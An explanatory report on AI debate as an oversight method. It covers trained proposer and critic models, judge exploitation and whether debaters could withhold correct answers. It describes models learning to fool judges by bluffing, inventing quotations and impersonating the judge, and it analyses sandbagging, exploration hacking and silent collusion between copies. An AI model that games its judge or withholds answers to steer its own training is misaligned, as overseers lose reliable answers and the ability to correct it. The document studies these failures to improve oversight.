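In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared two setups in which an AI model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the model argued for its choice as the judge's only adviser. The judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong, so rewarding the model for persuading the judge could have reinforced its mistakes. In open debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, the judge followed wrong choices much less often and correct choices slightly less often. The study used 128 questions per task. One of the two listed answers was always correct, and the researchers did not train any model on the verdicts.

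### Training a proposer and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained debaters without giving them answer options. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic in debates about mathematics problems like those in a well-known American school competition. The proposer wrote a solution ending in a final answer. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The researchers had an answer key, but the debaters' rewards did not depend on it.

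Half of the problems were for training and the other half were for testing accuracy, so memorised answers could not raise the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model without a critic, so the judge saw only the solution. In another run, they used rewards from the answer key instead of a judge.

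| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

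They consider it more important that the accuracy lasted. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, whereas with a critic it took longer to peak but stayed close to that level. Researchers need an answer key to find a peak and stop training there, and debate is meant for questions that have none.

The judge's reliability followed a similar pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient is more informative than the share of correct verdicts, because if three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random is right 70% of the time but has a coefficient of 0. The coefficient declined steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. The researchers suspect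 that this let the model keep learning mathematics when it would otherwise have learned to persuade the judge, but they have not established the mechanism.

### What the two roles learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, rely on shortcuts, declare problems flawed and impersonate the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

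One published example is a puzzle about nine letters. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in that order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. At lunch, letter 8 is already done. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 could arrive later, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. Including these cases gives 704, but the judge accepted 128. The proposer's solution also contained the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although the critic named Bob took no part in this version.

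In the runs with a critic, the proposer no longer showed these behaviours late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

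Another transcript shows a critic defeating a wrong answer without offering the right one. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. If one of them is *E*, the product is *E*(8 − *E*). The proposer argued that *E* could be as small as 3.62, which gives a product of about 15.86. The critic replied that no positive numbers satisfying the problem's conditions produce this value of *E*, so the product is impossible. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the answer. The actual minimum is about 15.97.

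As with change 90 in the outage example, the verdict was evidence against the wrong answer but didn't identify the right one. Kenton and colleagues chose the transcript as an example of an effective critique, so it shows that such debates can go well, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials with no length limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe whichever side wrote more. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy then collapsed. A critic that wins every time also makes the verdict useless for training, because neither correct nor incorrect proposals receive any reward.

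The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training stayed stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to learn to exploit the judge in debates unless the rules restrain them.

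The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its attack, whereas the proposer has to anticipate every possible objection. Some unfairness to the proposer may be acceptable, since users only need its first answer after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether the client is innocent or guilty. A word limit restricts sound objections as well as bluster, and 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain why a plausible cause could not have produced an outage.

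The critic also behaved worse when the judge was less able to solve the problems. In further runs, the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. The critic then bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A critic still helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more. With that reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding the reply had brought no benefit.

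These runs are probably closer to a debate in which nobody has found the answer. If a problem is too hard for the debaters, a weaker judge is unlikely to solve it either, so it must rely on what the debaters write.

### Variants that did not work

One failed variant resembled a two-answer debate. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it judged better, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. Seeing a correct solution was meant to help the judge find the errors in an incorrect one. But the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Such preferences can also decide which of two wrong answers wins. The test was preliminary, and neither solution's author could criticise the other solution, so two-answer debates with arguments might still work.

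In another variant without a critic, the proposer had to write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

In preliminary experiments, they also tried debates in which the judge could declare a draw, and debates with a critic that did not learn. Both did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

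A test with only a fifth of the training problems suggests why judges are so easy to exploit. The model trained on the answer key did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was smaller when a judge gave the rewards. Mathematical skills are often specific to one type of problem, whereas a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every type, even when the model has no correct answer to offer.

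### A critic that rejects everything

In a smaller training experiment by another group of researchers, the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic responded to the proposal once. In the longer version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic gave the final response.

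The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions, ending between the results of training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh language to call every solution inadequate. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

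Training compares solutions with each other, so accuracy could improve even as the judge got worse. For example, if the critic's attacks lead the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions but 95% of wrong ones, training still favours the correct ones.

Message length may partly explain the difference from Kenton and colleagues' results. Each message could have up to 768 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or somewhat under 600 words, about four times Kenton and colleagues' limit for critiques. The smaller experiment used only one random seed, so its curves could look different in another run.

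Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters could already solve most of these problems before training. They believe this is why the other group limited how much the model could reason, which made the problems harder. Problems that debaters can already solve produce few debates in which neither side could find the answer. The other group had also considered two-answer debates, but their debaters often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about trivial details. The researchers therefore chose proposer-critic debate to ensure that the debaters disagreed.

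### Selecting answers instead of training

Because training runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment imitated their effect by selecting from a large pool of samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model acting as judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then work out the effect of letting the proposer draw ten solutions and keep the one that did best with the judge, or letting the critic draw ten critiques and keep the most damaging one. With 20 rebuttals to every critique, this took over 50,000 responses and about $500 per question, so they studied only 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean.

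When the judge was given only the solutions, selecting the ones it rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critique prevented this drop. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference to accuracy. This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that the critic had to learn. The results may differ because selection can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, while training can develop new ones and apply them to every question. A critic that never changes might cope with the occasional tricks but not with those developed through training. Arcadia Alignment also caution that their questions may have been too easy, or the selection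 too weak, for a better critic to matter.

The effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics helped, mostly by finding an input that made the program give the wrong result. On another question, selecting stronger critiques did harm. The program was wrong, but even the best critics could not find an input that proved it.

One of the supposedly successful critiques was mistaken. The task was to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a network with a centre and two ends, starting from the centre, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 and found no fault with this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell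 to zero.

The correct number is 5. The first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end from there takes three more moves on average. The proposer and the critic both had the wrong number, but the verdict against the formula was right. The same miscalculation would have counted just as much against a correct formula, which would have given 5 instead of 4. In a debate where neither side knows the answer, a correct verdict does not show that the judge followed a valid argument.

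Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. For a second set of 30 questions, they required at least one success in 50 attempts. Both sets therefore exclude questions that the model never solved. The method could not have improved results on those questions, because there would have been no correct solution to select.

### When the judge can use an objection

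The experiments by Elasky and colleagues show more clearly when a critic helps, though they involved neither training nor selection. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The table compares debate to a setup in which a proposer defends its solution unopposed. Scores combine how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

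| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points. The last two changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at assessing solutions, and the judge checked less. Because these two problems occurred together and there were only five pairs, the results do not show which matters more.

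In the three pairs where debate helped, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is encouraging for debates in which the proposer is wrong. More rebuttals did not improve the results further. Replacing the critic with a second proposer who defended its own solution didn't help either, in a test on the programming problems.

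*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure. In the success, the task was to construct a tree-shaped network with *n* points so that a certain total equals *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1, so a total of 3 is impossible for three points, yet the program didn't reject it. The judge had accepted the program when there was no critic, but rejected it after checking this case. The critic only had to find one impossible request, which is easier than writing a correct program.

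In the failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for the input 0. The judge wrongly replied that the code treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program.

All of these judges were AI models, and people may respond to debates differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI judges on claims about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although this fall could be due to chance. One debater in each debate defended a true statement, so the results do not show how people would judge a debate between two false ones.

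### Did training produce answers the model could not find before?

Kenton and colleagues' training must have included many debates in which neither role had the correct answer. Even at its peak, the model trained with a critic got about 25% of the test problems wrong. If the critic had tried to solve them too, it would probably have failed on most of the same ones. If Chen's correlation of 0.80 between repeated attempts by one model held here, both attempts would be wrong on about 22% of the problems, and the critic would have had no correct answer to offer in roughly 85% of the debates about a wrong proposal. These numbers are rough because the correlation comes from other models and questions.

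Training still improved accuracy even though neither debater proposed a correct answer in a substantial share of the debates. Debates like these therefore don't prevent progress, as long as many others include a correct answer.

The results don't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Kenton and colleagues report average accuracy without breaking it down by difficulty or by how often the model solved each problem at the start. Suppose accuracy on 100 problems rises from 65% to 75%. The model may have gone from solving 20 problems half the time to solving them every time, or it may have learned to solve ten that it had never solved. Both changes produce the same average, but only the second would mean that training had produced correct answers that were missing before.

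Better verdicts alone would probably not have supplied many of those answers. Training with the answer key, which never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, still left the model wrong on 22.7% of the test problems, compared with 25.3% for debate. So replacing the judge and critic with perfect verdicts removed only about a tenth of the errors. This result comes from a single run with the answer key, and another training method might have got more out of the same verdicts. But it suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the model's failure to find or learn the solution, rather than from the judge.

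Using mathematics problems with a final answer also obscures part of what debate is supposed to test. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense, so a flawed step was weak evidence against the answer. The same thing happened with olympiad problems from the preceding few months, which they collected to check whether the models had simply memorised the answers. They now plan to use problems with a marking scheme, so that the judge can assess each step separately.

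## What if a debater knows the correct answer and withholds it?

A debater that has traced the outage to change 217 might still blame change 90, either because that answer earns more reward or because the debater wants to influence its own training. It is withholding the answer only in the second case. For example, a model that doesn't want to become better at tracing failures can give a wrong answer so that training doesn't reward it for tracing one correctly.

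Kenton and colleagues found it hard to train critics to convince the judge of the truth, which suggests how the first motive could arise. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge held too firmly to its first assessment. A debater may gain little from knowing the truth if its judge has either flaw.

As an example of the second motive, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) mentions debaters that never use certain good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. So a critic can also withhold a flaw it has found.

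### Does a debater that withholds lose?

Competition should discourage withholding, since a debater who withholds the best answer loses to one who proposes it, as in the vacation example from Irving and colleagues. The table applies this argument to the outage, showing a debater's chance of winning if the judge prefers change 217 to a wrong answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct or both are wrong, each debater wins half the time.

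| The debater | Opponent names 217 | Opponent blames another change |
|---|---|---|
| Names 217 | 50% | 80% |
| Withholds 217 and blames 90 | 20% | 50% |

Withholding 217 lowers a debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in both columns. A debater that only wants to win should therefore name 217 even if it expects its opponent to miss it. But if the judge preferred 217 to a wrong answer only 40% of the time, withholding it would raise that chance by 10 points in both columns.

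The table shows what a debater could win, but training responds only to what debaters actually do. If the opponent can't find change 217, a debater that withholds it still wins half of its debates, and no verdict shows that it could have won 80%. If the opponent finds the change in one debate out of ten, the judge at least hears the correct answer in those debates, but the withholding debater's average win rate falls only to 47%. Its losses can discourage it from blaming change 90, but they don't teach it to say "217".

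Withholding also has to be very consistent. Suppose the debater gives the correct answer, 217, in one attempt out of 1,000. Training affects it the same way as a less able debater that finds the answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the judge usually prefers the correct answer, training can make that answer more common, whatever the reason it was rare.

### When both debaters are the same model

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the debater and is about as likely to find change 217. But if the model has a reason to withhold it that applies in both roles, the copy will withhold it too. They don't need to exchange messages, because each is likely to reach the same decision separately. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar concern about deployed AI agents, whose separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same underlying system produces them.

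Irving and colleagues considered debaters that remember earlier debates and could use them to make better decisions. They argued that this memory doesn't change the best way to play, because the game is zero-sum. One debater would lose whatever the other gained from a long-term arrangement, so they have nothing to bargain over.

This argument is convincing if the debaters only want to win. If both also want to keep training from reinforcing some behaviour, they have a shared interest that the reward does not cancel. Suppose each copy values keeping change 217 out of the debate as much as an extra 40 percentage points of winning chance. If the opponent withholds 217, withholding it too is worth 50 + 40 = 90 points, compared with 80 for naming it. If the opponent names 217, withholding can no longer keep it out of the debate, so withholding is worth 20 points, compared with 50 for naming it.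 Both naming the answer is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both withholding it. Two copies of one model would probably end up in the same equilibrium.

With this judge, it is an equilibrium for both copies to withhold the answer only if keeping it secret is worth more than 30 points to each. With a judge who always recognises the correct answer, secrecy would have to be worth more than 50, so better judging makes withholding harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. A different model as the opponent might have no incentive to withhold the answer, but it would still have to find it, and capable models tend to fail on the same questions.

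### Why the average reward reveals nothing

Under a constant-sum pick-one verdict, one debater receives *r* and the other 1 − *r*. If the same model plays both, its average reward for the debate is

(*r* + 1 − *r*)/2 = ½

This holds for every debate, and so for the average over any number of debates. The reward curve stays at one half whether the model always finds the cause of the outage, never finds it, or always finds it but withholds it.

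Kenton and colleagues point out that a stable reward can hide learning, because both roles may be improving at once. To check, they matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until about 25%. After that there were no consistent gains, and no clear sign of a cycle in which each new strategy beat the last but lost to an older one. This fits with the accuracy on test problems, which also levelled off at around the 40% mark.

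The same check would work for two-answer debates. If the judge prefers the correct answer to a wrong one with probability *w*, and the later and earlier versions propose it with probabilities *p*₂ and *p*₁, the later version wins with probability

½ + (*w* − ½)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

With *w* = 0.8, a model that improved from 40% to 60% would beat its earlier version 56% of the time. A model that withheld the answer throughout would win 50% of these matches, as would a model that had never been able to find it. The check shows whether a model's answers are getting better, but if they aren't, it doesn't show why.

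In proposer-critic debate, a proposer that withholds the correct answer earns less reward, even if no opponent names that answer. If the judge accepts the correct answer, change 217, with probability 0.8 and change 90 with probability 0.3, a proposer that blames 90 earns 0.3 on average instead of 0.8. The critic's average rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so a model that plays both roles earns the same total either way. But training compares responses within the same role, so it favours a proposer's response that names 217 over one that blames 90.

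An overseer can also plot the proposer's reward separately from the critic's. A low reward might mean that the proposer is withholding, but it might also mean that the questions are hard or that the critic is good at attacking correct answers. A high reward is only weak evidence against withholding if the judge often accepts wrong answers.

### Debaters told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewards could overcome an instruction to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to solve each problem correctly in its private reasoning, then write a convincing solution with a subtle error that changed the final answer. This is close to withholding a known answer, except that the researchers told the proposer to do it. In one run, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending incorrect solutions and attacking correct ones. They did not change the judge's instructions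 or the rewards.

At first, the proposer followed its instructions, though often clumsily. It made unexplained leaps and gave final answers that its own calculations didn't support. Sometimes it revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The misleading critic was vague and quibbled about the wording of the problem. It often missed blatant errors or accepted plainly wrong mathematics.

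Accuracy started much lower than in the corresponding runs with normal instructions but recovered to a similar peak. Late in training, the proposer's behaviour looked the same as in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win. They estimate that the model took about the first 20% of training to learn this in the run with the weaker judge and no critic.

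The recovery also happened without a critic, so it didn't require competition. Correct solutions made it easier for the proposer to win, and that was enough. Without a critic, however, the model with the weaker judge later began to exploit the judge, as it did under normal instructions.

The run in which both roles had misleading instructions comes closest to one model withholding the correct answer on both sides. It used the weaker judge, and the proposer still reached roughly the usual peak accuracy for debate with that judge. Despite training, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws. The judge accepted many of them and gave worse verdicts. So one role can recover while the other continues to mislead, and an overseer who looks only at the proposer's accuracy would miss this.

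Kenton and colleagues call these runs a "relatively mild stress test". The model had no goal of its own to protect, and it could learn to ignore a sentence in its instructions. It also followed those instructions imperfectly, so training may have had some correct answers to reinforce from the start. A model that consistently withheld correct answers would not provide any. All of these runs used single-answer verdicts, so they don't show what would happen in a two-answer debate between two copies that both withhold.

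In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes a more demanding test. One group of researchers would give a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. Another group would then apply a method such as debate without knowing what the first group did, and the researchers would measure how much of the unwanted behaviour survived. The misbehaviour would be part of the model itself, so removing the instruction would not remove it.

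### Exploration hacking

Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a debater avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models built to do this could resist some reinforcement learning.

Buhl and colleagues discuss the problem in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch relies partly on future research. It concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The safety case has to establish that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that this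 remains true in use, and that the remaining mistakes can't add up to serious harm.

Exploration hacking threatens the first of these claims. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a local equilibrium, where training has settled, from an approximate global equilibrium, where no other strategy would earn either debater much more. They would accept diminishing returns from further training, along with outputs that look at least roughly reasonable, as evidence for a local equilibrium. Two copies that blame changes 90 and 301 could pass this test. But either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by naming 217, so they have not reached the global equilibrium that the safety case requires.

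Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the main reason training might converge on the wrong solution, but they describe this as "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck without any intent on the model's part. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model uses its knowledge of the training process to manipulate its own updates, because they assume the system is only slightly better than humans.

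Theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach the better of the two equilibria. According to UK AISI, learning theory guarantees a nearly optimal result only for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in an inferior solution. Training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One advantage is that researchers would only have to show that little reward was left to gain, without establishing what a model intends or even agreeing on a definition of scheming.

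This would not help with a debater that drops change 217 because the judge prefers 90, since that debater gives up no reward. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is bad. Exploration guarantees are therefore useful only with a judge who reliably rewards correct answers.

### How could researchers get such a guarantee?

Buhl and colleagues list six ideas. One is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best. If the best of 100 answers from the trusted model beats the debater's usual answer, the debater should probably have found something as good with more training. The best sample therefore sets a minimum for what the debater ought to achieve, but that minimum is low if the trusted model is much weaker than the debater.

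Two other ideas involve studying the network itself. Researchers could try to explain mathematically, from the model's internals, whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore. They could also look for signs that a little more training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward, which might indicate that the model had avoided something. A fifth idea is to study models deliberately built to hack exploration and use the results to argue that the model in question is unlikely to do it.

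The last idea is to hold one debater fixed and continue training the other against it. In the outage example, suppose debater A always blames change 90 and wins half of its debates. If further training teaches B to name 217 and A's win rate falls to 20% as a result, A was missing a better answer. If A's reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that A was not exploration hacking.

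But B may be unable to find change 217. If B started as a copy of A, it may be withholding the change for the same reason as A, and further training won't reinforce an answer that B never tries. The test then fails to detect that A is withholding the change, because B is withholding it too.

A fall in A's reward doesn't prove that A was withholding the correct answer. A may have searched for it and failed, or B may have learned to exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more. In this test, such a critic would make an honest proposer look as if it had withheld an answer.

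Buhl and colleagues admit they don't know how to get robust exploration guarantees and call this a major gap in their safety case. They are optimistic about the research, but strongly expect it to need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

### Can an overseer tell withholding from search failure?

Suppose the engineers later discover that change 217 caused the outage, although the debater never mentioned it. They could first look at the debater's private reasoning. If that reasoning identifies change 217 as the cause, the debater found the answer but may have dropped it only because it was hard to defend. Repeating the debate with a more capable judge could help show whether that was why. If the reasoning doesn't mention change 217, the debater may have missed it or may not have written down everything that influenced its answer.

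They could also ask the same question many more times. If 217 doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, the debater probably gives that answer less than 0.3% of the time, but this could be because it can't find the answer or because it never reveals it. Its complete absence can be suspicious, because a debater that guessed at random among the 400 changes would almost certainly name 217 at least once in 4,000 attempts. However, a debater that honestly considers the change irrelevant would also avoid it. If 217 does appear once, it could be a lucky guess.

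Hints are hard to interpret because they may also help a debater that isn't withholding anything. Suppose the engineers reveal that the cause is one of 20 changes to a settings file. A debater that guesses at random would now name 217 in 5% of attempts instead of 0.25%, even though it has no hidden knowledge. An overseer could instead urge the debater to try harder without giving it new information, but this can also improve an honest model's performance.

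*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other team had to identify them. The second team tried 16 sets of instructions, among other methods, and compared the results with those of a weaker model that it knew to be honest. Some honest models improved more than one of the withholding models did, sometimes in response to instructions that had nothing to do with the task. Comparing the models with the weaker one made the withholding models harder to identify, because each honest model responded to different instructions.

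At this stage, the team classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. One of these was the known honest model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team had expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. An overseer who overestimates a debater could likewise accuse it of withholding an answer that it never found. The team also looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. This correctly flagged one withholding model but also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust the method enough to rely on it.

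Another test is to ask an independent model. If it names change 217, the answer was possible to find, but perhaps not for this debater. Suppose the debater solves 80% of questions and the other model 60%. If their errors were independent, the weaker model would succeed where the stronger one failed on 12% of questions, without any withholding. One such question is therefore weak evidence of withholding, and an overseer would need to find considerably more of them than the two models' usual overlap in errors predicts. If the other model also misses change 217, the question may be too hard for both, or the other model may also have a reason to withhold the answer.

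Training the suspected debater on correct examples was the most useful method in the contest. A single worked example from the same kind of task restored the full performance of every withholding model. But some honest models improved too, by 10 percentage points in two cases, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been withholding. On tic-tac-toe, most models became almost perfect after one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Even with this method available, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it didn't have time to run the test on one withholding model's weak task.

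If an example doesn't help, that is some evidence of search failure, but it isn't conclusive. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore than models that withhold for reasons of their own. All of their tests also had clear correct answers, and they expect withholding may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the relevant task to remove any withholding, whether or not they can detect it. This requires correct examples from the same kind of task, such as earlier outages whose causes the engineers know. But when a model was withholding on only one task, training it on other tasks didn't reliably stop it. A debater that withholds only on unsolved outages could therefore be trained on all of these examples and still not name change 217.

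## Which changes to the rules help when no correct answer is proposed?

A judge who has to choose between changes 90 and 301 rewards a wrong answer either way. The rules could let the judge reject both answers, or reward a debater for admitting that it found nothing. Either rule can stop training from rewarding wrong answers, but the engineers still won't learn about change 217. To find that change, the debaters need more proposals to choose from, or narrower questions that lead them to it.

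### Letting the judge say "neither"

Suppose the judge may say "neither", in which case both debaters score 0. Blaming change 90 then earns a reward only if the judge believes the claim. But the game is no longer constant-sum, because the rewards add up to 1 if the judge names a winner and to 0 otherwise. Both debaters therefore have an incentive to keep the judge from saying "neither".

Suppose both debaters notice that the first errors appeared before either change went live, which rules out both answers. The table shows the average rewards of two evenly matched debaters if the judge, on hearing this, says "neither" where the rules allow it.

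| Rule | Both keep quiet | At least one mentions the early errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-one verdict | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| "Neither" pays 0 to each | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| "Neither" pays ½ to each | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

If a "neither" verdict gives both debaters a score of 0, keeping quiet is never worse than speaking up, and it is better if the opponent also keeps quiet. The debaters don't have to arrange this in advance. Kovařík and Carey describe the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect it to arise if an inconclusive debate hurts both debaters, or if both benefit when both answers seem good.

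Debaters can also end up withholding objections that mainly hurt the opponent. Suppose debater A knows a flaw in the case for change 301, and pointing it out would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 60% under a pick-one verdict. If pointing it out also makes the judge say "neither" a quarter of the time, A's chance falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, so A doesn't mention the flaw.

Giving each debater ½ point when the judge answers "neither" removes their reason to stay silent, but it rewards them for confusing the judge. For example, a debater who blames change 301 against an opponent who blames change 217 may win only 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.2. If it can confuse the judge into answering "neither", it scores 0.5. Allowing draws also brought no benefit in a preliminary trial by Kenton and colleagues.

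A better solution is to give each answer its own critic, as under a single-answer verdict. The critic of change 90 has no stake in change 301, so it gains by mentioning the early errors. The critic of change 301 also gains by mentioning them. The judge can still reject both answers.

This change adds two roles to every question, and critics may learn to attack correct answers too. The extra computation could be modest, since Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate.

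*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, proposes letting debaters concede. The judge scores each turn separately. A debater gets 1 point for a seemingly decisive objection to the opponent's last argument, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. If B points out that the errors came before change 90, A loses 2 points but can then concede without losing more. A could instead invent a reply that convinces the judge, which would earn A 1 point, but A would lose 2 if B refuted it. On average, A gains from inventing replies only if B refutes fewer than half of them. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 2, a convincing lie would always gain points on average, because the debate might end before B could answer.

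This game isn't constant-sum either. If every argument, true or false, has a reply that can fool the judge, debaters may concede at once to avoid further losses. Honest debaters also concede at once when they have nothing to object to, so an overseer can't easily tell the two cases apart. After a discussion in the comments, the essay's author admitted having little argument for preferring this scoring to a zero-sum game.

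Cooperation can still help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The two models weren't trained during the comparison, so it doesn't show how a shared reward would change their behavior.

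### Paying a debater that finds nothing

Another rule gives the proposer a fixed reward *s* for saying "no answer found". *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses such a reward to control how often a model stops reasoning without giving an answer. Under a single-answer verdict, an answer's expected reward is the probability that the judge accepts it, so the debater should propose it only if that probability is above *s*. With *s* = 0.3, a debater still blames change 90 if the judge would accept that answer 35% of the time, and withholds change 217 if the judge would accept the long explanation only 25% of the time.

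To see how *s* trades missed answers against false ones, suppose a debater's best answers to 100 questions are as follows:

- 40 correct answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time
- 20 correct answers that the judge accepts 25% of the time
- 25 wrong answers that the judge accepts 35% of the time
- 15 wrong answers that the judge accepts 10% of the time

| *s* | Correct answers proposed | Wrong answers proposed | "No answer found" |
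|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

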